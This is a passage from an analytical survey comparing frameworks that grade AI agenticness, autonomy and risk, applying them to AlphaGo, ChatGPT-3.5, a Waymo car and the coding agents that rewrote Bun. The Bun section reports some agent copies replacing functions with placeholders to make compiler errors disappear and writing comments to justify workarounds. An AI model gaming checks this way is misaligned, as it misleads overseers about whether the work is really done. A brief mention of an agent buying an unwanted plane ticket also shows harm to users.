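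Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil object in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that Feng and colleagues provide no way to assess an agent's capabilities or the consequences of giving it more autonomy. They grade capability and permitted autonomy separately, in five levels each. An agent's capability sets the most autonomy it may have, which reviewers then lower until the risk is acceptable. In assessing risk, for example, the paper counts a coding agent's changes to a repository as reversible, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

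The upper limit is a problem for simple systems, because those at the lowest capability level are allowed to act only when a human calls on them. This would probably rule out the unattended calculator agent, however harmless it is. But Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tightly constrained.

The TrustX framework of July 2026 adds the most. Liu and colleagues adopt Feng and colleagues' five levels and treat L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. Only L5 settles a system's overall tier by itself, while L3 and L4 matter in borderline cases. The tier otherwise depends on twelve dimensions, and one of these is autonomy again, this time graded by human supervision. The others are:

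- the scope of the system's decisions, the actions it may take, the systems it can reach and its control over other agents;
- how many people a failure could affect, whether its actions are reversible and whether risks build up over time;
- its memory, the sensitivity of its data, the harm that could come from combining data, and the routes by which data could leave.

Liu and colleagues rate seven typical kinds of system as an illustration.

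| Kind of system | Autonomy level | Dimensions with the highest score, 3 | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | L5 | Autonomy, build-up of risk over time, memory, data sensitivity | High |
| Physical agents | L5 | Autonomy, permitted actions, people affected, reversibility | High |
| Tool-using agents | L3 | Systems reached, routes for data to leave | High |
| Transaction agents | L3 | None | Medium |
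| Decision support | L1–L2 | Data sensitivity | High |
| Knowledge assistants | L1–L2 | None | Medium |
| Code autocompletion | L1 | None | Medium |

Below L5, the autonomy level is a weak predictor of the risk tier. Decision support is rated high-risk, even though a human makes every final decision, because some of these systems use regulated medical or financial data. Its average score of 1.42 alone would put it below medium risk.

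The rating of transaction agents looks like a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe them as executing purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for permitted actions, the score for systems that only read or advise. Their rubric gives a 3 to systems with full authority to execute transactions, and a single 3 puts a system in the high-risk tier. A separate checklist includes processing financial transactions, but it affects only which safeguards the framework recommends, so ticking that box would leave the agents in the medium tier.

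## The same systems scored under each scheme

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have already profiled AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and a Waymo car. The group of coding agents that rewrote Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, in May 2026 is a much newer system. Scoring all four under the other schemes shows how much a system's rank depends on the choice of dimensions.

### The agents that rewrote Bun

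In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Bun's creator Sumner (2026) explains that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand. He wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes this causes. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

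The agents ran in about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop that gave different jobs to several copies of the model. Typically, one copy translated a file or fixed an error, two others reviewed the change for faults, and a fourth applied corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning behind them. Up to 64 copies worked at once. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, and Sumner merged just over a million new lines. He reports 19 known regressions (faults the rewrite introduced), all since fixed.

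One engineer, Sumner, supervised all of this. Before the agents started, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. During the run he read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, copies working in the same folder interfered with one another's unsaved changes, so he had Claude forbid the commands responsible. Later, some copies got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with placeholders, and others wrote long comments to excuse workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. At the end he checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands and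 merged the code.

He can't have read everything closely, because finishing the final million lines in 11 days would have meant reading about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He mainly checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the new code with the old himself. Willison (2026), a developer outside the project, calls it an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", though he was commenting on Sumner's own account.

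### The scores

Scores marked (P) are ratings published by the scheme's authors. Unmarked scores apply the scheme's definitions to systems its authors didn't rate. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Shavit and colleagues set levels, so "high", "medium" and "low" in their schemes only compare these four systems with one another.

| Scheme, with its dimensions in order | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo car | Bun agents |
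|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | High, high, high, high | Medium, low, medium, low | High, high, medium, high | Medium, medium, high, medium |
| Shavit and colleagues: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Medium, low, low, high | Medium, medium, medium, low | Medium, high, high, high | High, high, medium, medium |
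| Bent: environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence | Intermediate, threshold, threshold, threshold, threshold | Fails the entry test | Intermediate, threshold, intermediate, intermediate, intermediate | Advanced, threshold, intermediate, intermediate, intermediate |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 3, 1, 2, 1 (P) | 2, 2, 3, 3 (P) | 4, 4, 4, 2 (P) | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
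| Aguirre: strong properties, and the resulting tier | Intelligence (P): RT-1 | Generality: RT-1 | Autonomy (P), perhaps intelligence: RT-1 or RT-2 | Autonomy, generality, probably intelligence: RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Morris and colleagues: performance and generality | Exceptional Narrow (P) | Emerging AGI (P) | Competent or Expert Narrow | At least Emerging AGI |
| Morris and colleagues: autonomy | 3, Collaborator | 2, Consultant | 5, Agent | 4, Expert |
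| Mitchell and colleagues: control of the program | Router | Simple processor | Not scored | Fully autonomous agent |
| Feng and colleagues: autonomy | L5 | L1 | L4 or L5 | L4 |

### Reasons for the unmarked scores

**Chan and colleagues.** AlphaGo worked out its own strategy, plays without anyone approving its moves, maximises its chance of winning and plans ahead. A Waymo car needs only a destination, acts directly and makes decisions that build on one another, but it balances several aims instead of maximising one quantity. ChatGPT-3.5 can handle a vague request, though only in conversation. It plans little and affects the world through its readers. Its training rewarded answers that people liked but didn't give it one clear objective. The Bun agents had measurable targets, such as the number of failing tests. They score medium on the other three dimensions because the old code and the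 guide specified much of the work, and Sumner controlled the merge and decided the order of the main stages.

Under Shavit and colleagues' scheme, AlphaGo has a hard but narrow goal, and its environment is a single board game. It can't handle surprises outside that game, but it plays very reliably without help. ChatGPT-3.5 answers unfamiliar questions in many fields, but it has no tools and people have to check its answers. The self-driving car also has a narrow goal, but it copes with busy roads and unexpected events with little help. The Bun agents used many tools to do a long job that Sumner thinks would have taken three engineers about a year. He had to change the process when they went wrong, so their adaptability and independent execution are medium.

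**Bent.** Bent's entry test excludes ChatGPT-3.5 because it is a basic chatbot. AlphaGo adapts its moves to the position, but it relies on training before the game, needs people for technical problems, has one fixed goal and tracks only one game. The car steers around obstacles, like Bent's delivery robot. It also handles most surprises, balances priorities and keeps track of its surroundings, though any lasting learning probably depends on engineers. The Bun agents combined tools in new ways and wrote some of their own workflows, but their model didn't learn during the job, and Sumner set their aims and dealt with recurring failures. Shared files preserved earlier decisions.

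**Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.** The Bun agents did most of the work independently but relied on Sumner for critical decisions (A.3). They made substantial changes to widely used software, but people decided whether it reached users (E.3). They coordinated many difficult subgoals (GC.4), and their model works in several domains (G.3). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same four levels. The dimensions don't measure how many copies work together or how fast they work, so 64 copies of a 2026 model get the same profile as one copy of a 2024 model.

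**Aguirre.** ChatGPT-3.5's rating can be inferred from that of its successor, GPT-4, which Aguirre considers strong only in generality. The Bun agents used a general-purpose model to do a long, consequential job without step-by-step approval. One programming job isn't enough evidence that the model matches experts across a broad range of tasks, but Aguirre already rated OpenAI's older o3 as strong in intelligence. The model would belong in RT-4 if it exceeded his computation caps, but Sumner doesn't give the figures needed to check.

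**Morris and colleagues** name ChatGPT without a version and describe all their placements as approximate. They would probably put a fully self-driving car at Exceptional or Superhuman. A Waymo car has more limits than that, but it carries passengers without a driver, so it is presumably at least as good as a median driver. The Bun agents look expert at this task, but that is little evidence of how well they would do most other cognitive tasks.

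On the autonomy scale, AlphaGo's score is based on the example of a chess program that players train with. ChatGPT-3.5 does substantial work only when someone asks. The Waymo car drives by itself and asks for help when necessary, which fits the scale's description of a fully autonomous system. The Bun agents led most of the work, with guidance and feedback from Sumner.

Under Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, AlphaGo is closest to a router because its neural networks choose which lines of play a fixed search program explores. ChatGPT-3.5 only produces text for the user, while the Bun agents wrote and ran new code. The car has no score because its level depends on how its software divides control between models and ordinary code, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't describe.

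**Feng and colleagues.** Nobody helps AlphaGo choose its moves during a game. ChatGPT-3.5 is at L1 because Staufer and colleagues give regular chat that level. The car is at L5 if only the passenger counts as its user, and at L4 if the remote staff who help in unusual cases count too. The Bun agents are closest to L4 because they did the work and left final approval to Sumner, but he could step in and redirect them at any time, which is a feature of L2.

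### Which systems rank above which

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published scores for four systems, including (3, 3, 4, 3) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. If a row has no negative differences, the first system dominates the second.

| Pair | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude minus AlphaGo | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | Claude dominates |
| Claude minus ChatGPT-3.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | Claude dominates |
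| Waymo minus AlphaGo | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 | Waymo dominates |
| Waymo minus Claude | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | Incomparable |
| Waymo minus ChatGPT-3.5 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | Incomparable |
| AlphaGo minus ChatGPT-3.5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Incomparable |

Dominance therefore orders three of the six pairs. If the four dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, it would order fewer than one pair on average. The dimensions mostly rise together in this group, but four systems are too few to show that they generally do.

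Generality is the only dimension that stops the Waymo car from dominating both language models. Without it, the car would rank above all three other systems, and dominance would order five of the six pairs. Raising the car's generality one level, from G.2 to G.3, would have the same effect. Someone who regards route planning, reading traffic signs and predicting pedestrians' behavior as separate domains might well do that. The GC.3 for ChatGPT-3.5 is doubtful, but lowering it to GC.2 would leave the same three pairs incomparable.

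Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Bun agents leaves the count unchanged because their profiles are identical. But scoring the agents only on the job they did, rather than on what their model can do, would arguably put them at G.2, like the car. The car would then dominate them, and they would no longer dominate ChatGPT-3.5.

On the scores in the large table, all eight schemes agree on how to rank only one pair of systems. They place the Bun agents above ChatGPT-3.5, although Morris and colleagues' scheme does so only if autonomy is included. No scheme ranks ChatGPT-3.5 above any of the other three systems, but several treat it as tied or incomparable with one of them.

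AlphaGo dominates the Bun agents under Chan and colleagues' scheme, but the agents dominate AlphaGo under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Chan and colleagues don't grade breadth or the importance of the environment, so being confined to a board game doesn't lower AlphaGo's scores. AlphaGo also gains from having found its own strategy, while the Bun agents had half a million lines of existing code to follow. Its dominance under Chan and colleagues' scheme depends on rating its directness as high. Someone who thinks that moves in a game hardly "affect the world" would rate it low, which would make the two systems incomparable.

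### AlphaGo's autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo's autonomy as intermediate, while Aguirre treats it as a controllable tool whose only strong property is intelligence. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, it has the highest level of autonomy. All three ratings fit the same facts. AlphaGo chooses every move, people decide when it plays, and nothing outside the game changes unless somebody acts on the result.

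In rating AlphaGo's autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count both its independent play and its reliance on people to run the games. Aguirre requires complex actions that matter in the real world, so playing Go independently isn't enough, however long the game. Feng and colleagues consider only how much the user takes part while the system works, and AlphaGo's user takes no part. If a company used the same kind of program to run a power grid, Aguirre would rate the program's autonomy as strong, but the other two ratings might not change.

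AlphaGo also creates a problem for converting levels between scales. Staufer and colleagues equate A.3 with L2, where the user shares the planning. AlphaGo is at A.3, but no user helps plan its moves. The conversion doesn't work for a system that is independent within a very narrow domain, though it may suit the office products they studied.

### The Waymo car's rank

The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, and is tied for the highest goal complexity. In Aguirre's scheme it may belong in RT-1, the same tier as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5. It is strong in autonomy but not in generality, so its tier depends on whether it is also strong in intelligence.

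For a car, that means driving as well as human experts, and it isn't obvious who counts as an expert. If an experienced taxi driver does, a car that carries paying passengers without a driver could qualify, which would put it in RT-2. If the standard is a rally driver or a police pursuit driver, it probably wouldn't. The choice matters in practice because RT-2 has much stricter requirements for training and deployment. The same uncertainty means Morris and colleagues, who would compare the car with skilled drivers, could rate it either Competent or Expert.

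RT-1 would be a surprisingly low tier for a car, which can injure or kill people. Aguirre's three properties don't measure physical danger, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the car E.4 largely because it operates in a physical environment. Regulators could probably still demand a safety case for the car in RT-1, but they would have to judge its risks separately from its three ratings.

### Thirty commercial agents

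Staufer and colleagues applied parts of several schemes to real products in their 2025 index, which describes the market as of 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and admitted 30 of them. Each had to meet all four agency criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. It also needed either enough public interest or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or otherwise prominent. It had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people could use without software engineering skills.

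The index requires all four agency criteria, so a high level on one can't make up for a low level on another. AlphaGo reaches the required autonomy, A.3, but it plays only one game and can't choose tools or write to a computer. ChatGPT-3.5 falls short on autonomy and has no tools. The candidates included no cars, but a Waymo car would fail because the index excludes products that work in only one domain, even though it has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published profiles. The index does include Claude Code, the product behind the Bun rewrite. Anthropic advertises it for coding, but Staufer and colleagues found that it can do general-purpose tasks through code.

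Once a product is admitted to the index, only its autonomy gets a level, on Feng and colleagues' scale. The other three criteria are pass or fail, so the index doesn't produce a full profile of any product.

| Kind of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | ChatGPT Agent, L2–L4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | Perplexity Comet, L4–L5 |
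| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a customer designs the agent, often L3–L5 once it is running | HubSpot Breeze, L1–L3 in design and L5 in use |

Most products have a range of levels because users can run them in different ways. Claude Code's range is L1–L4. In its planning mode it is much like a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking. A range covering four of the five levels is little help in judging whether Claude Code is more autonomous than another product, but it is useful to someone deciding which mode to allow. For platforms that customers use to build agents, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. HubSpot Breeze's L5 rating is therefore for what a customer can build, and some customers may run something much more restricted.

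The index is based on public documents and demonstrations, not on tests of how the agents behave. The documents had no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously don't. A product with no way to stop it would be less controllable than even Feng and colleagues' L5, which includes an emergency off-switch.

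### Whether raters agree

The index also provides some evidence on whether different people would score a product the same way. Seven of its authors filled in the fields, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent, and settled them by discussion. They also used a language model to check for errors and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Companies responded for 23 per cent of the products but made substantive comments on only four products.

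The 2.7 per cent discrepancy rate doesn't measure agreement between independent raters, because a reviewer who can see the first answer may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. Many fields also record plain facts, such as where a company is incorporated, on which two careful people should agree. Only 30 of the fields record autonomy levels, so the annotators could have disagreed about every one of them and still reported just 37 discrepancies in total. There is no sign that this happened, but the overall rate doesn't rule it out.

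Each annotator handled certain types of field for all the products, so the same person may have assigned most of the autonomy levels. This helps keep the levels consistent, because one person is likely to draw the line between L3 and L4 in the same place each time, but it isn't evidence that other people would draw it there.

The other published scores have been checked less. Neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nor Morris and colleagues report a second set of ratings, and Morris and colleagues write that unambiguous classification will need a standard set of test tasks. Such tasks could show how well a system performs, but not whether remote staff count as a car's users or whether a game counts as part of the world.

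To test agreement properly, several people would have to score the same systems separately, using the same documents. They would also have to score the same configuration of each system. Otherwise, one rater might put Claude Code at L1 and another at L4 only because they were thinking of different modes.

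## Where the schemes agree, where they differ, and why

AlphaGo ranks above the Bun agents under one scheme and below them under another, although nobody disputes what either system does. The schemes divide agenticness into different dimensions, and even dimensions with similar names can measure different things.

The table matches nine properties to the dimensions of six schemes. A match is close if a dimension is mainly about the property. It is partial if the property is only one part of a dimension, or if the dimension covers only part of the property. "Absent" means no dimension in the scheme grades the property. The two schemes that grade only autonomy would be marked "absent" in nearly every row, so they are discussed later, outside the table.

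| Property | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Duke scheme | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Aguirre | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human involvement | Close: directness of impact | Close: independent execution | Close: autonomy | Close: autonomy | Partial: autonomy | Close: autonomy |
| Freedom to choose the method | Close: underspecification | Partial: adaptability | Partial: autonomy | Partial: autonomy | Absent | Partial: autonomy |
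| Aiming at an objective | Close: goal-directedness | Absent | Close: goal-directed behaviour | Partial: goal complexity | Absent | Absent |
| Planning through many steps | Close: long-term planning | Partial: goal complexity | Partial: goal-directed behaviour | Close: goal complexity | Partial: autonomy | Absent |
| Size of the effect on the world | Absent | Absent | Partial: environmental interaction | Close: efficacy | Partial: autonomy | Absent |
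| Breadth of tasks | Absent | Partial: goal and environmental complexity | Partial: learning and adaptation | Close: generality | Close: generality | Close: generality |
| Learning from experience | Absent | Partial: adaptability | Close: learning and adaptation | Absent | Partial: generality | Partial: generality |
| Skill | Partial: underspecification | Partial: all four | Partial: autonomy | Partial: generality | Close: intelligence | Close: performance |
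| Memory over time | Absent | Absent | Close: temporal coherence | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only 18 of the 54 comparisons are close matches, while 20 are partial matches and 16 are not matches. Chan and colleagues' scheme and Aguirre's share no close matches, so a system's scores could rise on every dimension of one and hardly change on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme overlaps with both. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, independent execution could count as partial because it also grades reliability.

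### What the schemes share

All six schemes treat agenticness as a matter of degree, though some also set cutoffs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity without a goal isn't an agent, and the Duke scheme has an entry test. Aguirre rates each property only as strong or weak, but the Keep the Future Human website also has a finer table of system classes. One class is "partial" AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". A possible example is OpenAI's o3 with tools and a scaffold.

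All six also grade human involvement in some form, as do Mitchell and colleagues and Feng and colleagues. Human involvement has five close matches, more than any other property. All six grade skill too, but four do so only through a dimension that is mainly about something else. Schemes with other aims can leave out human involvement. Bengio and colleagues' three pillars don't explicitly include oversight, and Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework has no autonomy scale. Both describe the system itself, whereas supervision depends partly on the people around it.

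None of the six schemes grades consciousness, so two evaluators can assign the same scores while disagreeing completely about whether machines have minds.

### What counts as autonomy

Most authors treat autonomy as a basic dimension, but Chan and colleagues consider it a mixture of things they would rather separate. The schemes count different things as autonomy, which gives this view some support.

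| Authors | What raises a system's autonomy |
|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Behaviour that comes from optimisation, repeated interaction with an environment and, at the top, the system's own motivation |
| Chan and colleagues | Not a dimension: it overlaps with all four of theirs, and most with directness of impact |
| Shavit and colleagues | Not a dimension by that name: independent execution rises when the system reliably needs less human help |
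| Duke scheme | Working without constant guidance, including when something goes wrong |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Performing more of the tasks without direction or control |
| Aguirre | Doing long or consequential tasks without much oversight, or being easy to adapt so that it could |
| Morris and colleagues | Taking over more of the work and the initiative from a person |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over which parts of a program run, and when |
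| Feng and colleagues | A design that involves the user less |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention three philosophical ideas that help to sort this list. Negative freedom is freedom from outside constraints, positive freedom is the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, and "degrees of freedom" are the range of actions available. A system can have a lot of one and little of another. A program that issues parking fines without review has a lot of negative freedom but few degrees of freedom, because it can do only one thing. A research agent that could finish a month's project alone has a lot of positive freedom, but little negative freedom if its owner has to approve every step.

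Feng and colleagues' scale mostly measures negative freedom, while independent execution mostly measures positive freedom. Aguirre's criterion requires both, since the system must be able to do demanding tasks and must do them, or easily be able to, without much oversight. So a claim that one system is more autonomous than another is hard to check until the speaker names a scheme.

Chan and colleagues' objection applies mainly to the broader definitions. Feng and colleagues avoid much of it by grading only the user's involvement and leaving the system's abilities and tools to other measures. A narrow definition works as long as readers know it is narrow, but they can easily miss this when even role names such as "consultant" mean different things in different schemes.

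### One objective or several

A system can score high on one scheme's goal dimension and low on another's. Chan and colleagues rate a system as more goal-directed if it has a single quantifiable objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goals as more complex if it has several competing objectives, as with a drone that has to search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

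A simpler drone that only maximises the area it searches has low goal complexity, but its goal-directedness is high because its objective is as clear as possible. The drone with three aims has higher goal complexity, and its goal-directedness depends on how it trades off those aims.

A search drone's designers might combine its aims into one formula, such as area searched minus twice the energy used, with a large penalty for hazards. A flight that covers 40 square kilometres with 10 units of energy then scores 20, and one that covers 30 with 4 units scores 22. A drone that reliably chooses the second flight is pursuing a quantifiable objective, and it could score high on both goal-directedness and goal complexity. If the operators only tell it to search widely and be sensible about the battery, and its choices follow no consistent trade-off, its goal-directedness falls while its goal complexity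 stays about the same. The two dimensions therefore need separate scores, even though they don't always conflict.

The Duke scheme's "goal-directed behaviour" is easy to confuse with Chan and colleagues' "goal-directedness" because the names are so similar. But the higher levels of the Duke dimension involve balancing priorities and forming new goals, so a system's score on it tends to rise with goal complexity.

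Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "goal complexity" depends mainly on how a goal breaks down into parts. Shavit and colleagues use the same name but include how hard the goal would be for a human, and they add that a goal may include target levels of reliability, speed and safety. Winning at Go is a single, extremely hard goal, so AlphaGo scores higher under Shavit and colleagues' definition.

### Competence and breadth

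Suppose an AI agent books hotels correctly in 60 per cent of attempts, and an update raises this to 95 per cent without changing anything else. The score for independent execution rises in Shavit and colleagues' scheme, as does the score for performance in Morris and colleagues' scheme. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, only the score for underspecification can rise. The agent's level in Feng and colleagues' scheme stays the same because its design hasn't changed, although their proposed test of assisted performance might produce a different result.

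Another update lets the same agent answer legal questions, analyse data and translate, with as much supervision as before. This raises the agent's generality in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme and its goal complexity in Shavit and colleagues' scheme. It may also make the agent count as general under Aguirre's scheme and Morris and colleagues' scheme. The agent's scores in Chan and colleagues' scheme need not change.

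One reason to include competence is that Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as reliable enough that a reasonable user could trust them with complex goals in certain circumstances. But an incompetent agent can get a low score and still do harm, as the unwanted plane ticket to Japan showed.

Recording competence separately seems better on balance. A low combined rating could mean that people supervise the system closely or that it often fails, and the reader can't tell which. Anyone who wants a combined rating can still calculate one from the separate scores.

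It also helps when authors state which properties their definition requires. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims that a system is AGI, rates Levels of AGI highly for making clear that its definition doesn't require autonomy. Morris and colleagues would count a model as an AGI if it beat most skilled adults at most non-physical tasks, even if it only answered questions, whereas Aguirre would count that model only if somebody could easily make it act alone.

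### Designs, deployments and possibilities

The schemes also differ in what they score. For example, an email assistant might draft replies and send them after its user clicks "approve". The user can turn approval off in the settings, but hasn't.

Feng and colleagues would look at the assistant's design, which allows more than one level depending on the setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would look mainly at its deployment, in which it acts through a human. Aguirre would also count what the assistant could become if someone changed one setting. Morris and colleagues would rate its performance by its potential and its autonomy by how it is used.

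Chan and colleagues define long-term planning by what people designed or trained a system to do, but directness of impact by whether the system affects the world without a human in between. Turning off human approval of a system's actions therefore changes its directness of impact without changing its long-term planning.

The choice matters because different people control different parts of an agent. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, who broadly sets the agent's capabilities; the system deployer, who adds tools and an interface; and the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model, OpenAI and an app company share the deployer's role, and a customer is the user. A rule for model developers can't depend on whether each customer leaves approval switched on, though a rule for a hospital or a bank probably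 should.

### Purposes, sources and units of analysis

Much of the disagreement over competence and breadth comes from the schemes' different purposes. Morris and colleagues want to track progress towards AGI, so they need to know how well a system performs and on how many tasks. They can leave out autonomy because a model can make progress in a laboratory before anybody decides how to use it. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that combine all three of his properties until people can guarantee that those systems are secure. He fears that they will replace people, and a system must do many jobs well to be a good replacement.

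Chan and colleagues want to anticipate harm, which a system can cause without being competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to fit rules to different products, so they include breadth to help decide whether rules for one sector are enough. Lassiter and Bent want comparable research, and they can also use their five dimensions to classify existing tests. Some overlap between dimensions matters less for them than it would for a regulator who had to add up the scores.

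The research each scheme draws on better explains their differences over autonomy and goals. Chan and colleagues came to agency partly from research on automated decision-making, which studies the use of algorithms to make decisions without human intervention in areas such as courts and public services. They say their own work differs by emphasising systems that receive a task without low-level instructions (underspecification) and systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods (long-term planning). These two properties distinguish the new systems from the old ones, which were already autonomous in the sense of acting without a human.

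Their goal dimension fits reinforcement learning, which uses a single numerical reward. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew instead on hierarchical planning and on optimisation with several objectives, where the hard part is dividing a goal into parts and balancing them. It isn't surprising that the first dimension gives a higher score to a system with a clear target, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's to one with a complicated target.

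The unit of analysis depends partly on who has to act on the score. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's decision, so they score the design. Mitchell and colleagues, who think nobody should build fully autonomous agents, score the program by how much of its flow the model controls. Aguirre wants to use the score to decide which models developers may train, before there are any deployments to score.

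### Testing the explanation on two other schemes

These explanations are based on the schemes they explain, so they could fit those schemes and still be wrong. Two lesser-known schemes provide a rough test.

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a blockchain-based global registry of AI agents. It sorts agents into four risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable, modelled on the EU's AI Act. The scheme measures oversight and consequences, as one with this purpose should. Its attributes are autonomy, decision-making complexity (the intricacy of the agent's tasks and environment), adaptability and impact potential (the scope and scale of the consequences of its actions).

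The source material predicts less. Chaffer and colleagues begin with three philosophical principles, rationality, ethical grounding and goal alignment, and present the four attributes as practical proxies for them. Autonomy and adaptability have some connection with rationality, but impact potential is a poor proxy for goal alignment. In their example, an agent that directs a city's disaster response could save the city or coordinate its destruction. Its potential impact is enormous either way, but its goals are aligned only if it saves the city. As in Chan and colleagues' scheme, a loyal system and a disloyal one could have the same scores.

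The unit of analysis is also inconsistent. The attributes describe an agent, but the examples for each tier are based on field of use, with financial management under high risk and personal assistants under minimal risk. A personal assistant that manages its owner's savings seems to belong in both tiers.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, models a scale on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. It runs from fixed automation (AAI-0) to full AGI (AAI-4), with ten axes scored from 0 to 1:

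- autonomy, generality, planning, memory, and the use of tools;
- self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, accurate probability estimates, and economic throughput.

Chojecki's scheme includes skill and breadth, as a scheme for tracking progress to AGI should. It has the same broad purpose as the scheme by Morris and colleagues, but only Chojecki makes autonomy a condition of AGI. Their sources may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues began with definitions of AGI, while Chojecki also drew on companies' plans for automating office work, where running without staff is a large part of the aim.

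Chojecki measures autonomy by counting the actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 50, a script that makes 50 clicks in a row scores 1 before calibration, and a research agent that stops for help after 20 actions scores 0.4. Fixed automation at AAI-0 needs a calibrated score of at least 0.95 on its scripted workflows, while agents at AAI-1 need 0.5 and even full AGI needs only 0.9. The tasks differ, so these thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles Chan and colleagues' example of a factory robot that is highly autonomous and hardly an agent.

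The ten scores are also combined into an overall index, a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together so that strength on one axis can't easily make up for weakness on another. A zero on any weighted axis makes the whole index zero. Both AAI-0 and AAI-1 have zero self-revision by definition, so a fixed script and an agent that plans and uses tools both get an index of zero, and only the separate thresholds for each level distinguish them.

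Economic throughput, the number of good-enough tasks completed per hour divided by the hourly cost, also makes the index depend on price. If a price cut doubled a system's score on this axis from 0.4 to 0.8, its index would rise by about 7 per cent under the default weights, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. That makes some sense for a buyer comparing automation products, but very little for a measure of agenticness. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses an index with the same name but reports a separate worst-case result for each family of abilities, so a zero in one family does not affect the others.

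A scheme's purpose, sources and units are therefore a better guide to its broad character than to its exact list of dimensions, because an author with a clear purpose still has plenty of choice about which dimensions to include.

### What recurs in 21 papers

In July 2026, Raji and Bashir published the most systematic evidence on which attributes recur. They searched for work from 2020 to 2025 on governing agentic AI and found more than 3,000 results. They narrowed these to 995 papers on AI governance, then removed 552 on physical autonomous devices and 389 on other kinds of AI. Of the remaining 54, they kept the 21 that were peer-reviewed.

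Counting the papers they list under each attribute gives these totals:

| Attribute | Papers, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Environmental interaction | 14 |
| Learning capability | 13 |
| Workflow optimisation | 9 |
| Multi-agent systems | 9 |
| Temporal coherence | 1 |

The top five attributes are close to the Duke scheme without temporal coherence. They look like a consensus partly because the same papers account for much of each total. Seven papers appear under every attribute except temporal coherence. Four appear under none, and three of those discuss agency as a legal relationship, in which the important questions are who the principal is and who pays for harm.

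Some of the classifications are also loose. Raji and Bashir list Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper only under goal complexity, which none of its four dimensions measures directly. They don't list it under environmental interaction, although one of its dimensions is how directly a system affects the world. They find temporal coherence only in Bent's paper, but note that other authors discuss memory in different words. The totals are therefore a more reliable guide to which ideas authors mention than to which dimensions they share.

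The review's selection of papers also affects its list of eight attributes, which includes neither generality nor the size of a system's impact. The review excludes papers on cars, drones and military equipment, which might have given impact more prominence, and its peer-review rule excludes works such as OpenAI's white paper. The review is good evidence that writers on agentic software keep returning to goals, autonomy and adaptation, but weak evidence that these are the right dimensions or that different writers mean the same thing by them.

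### One common set or several

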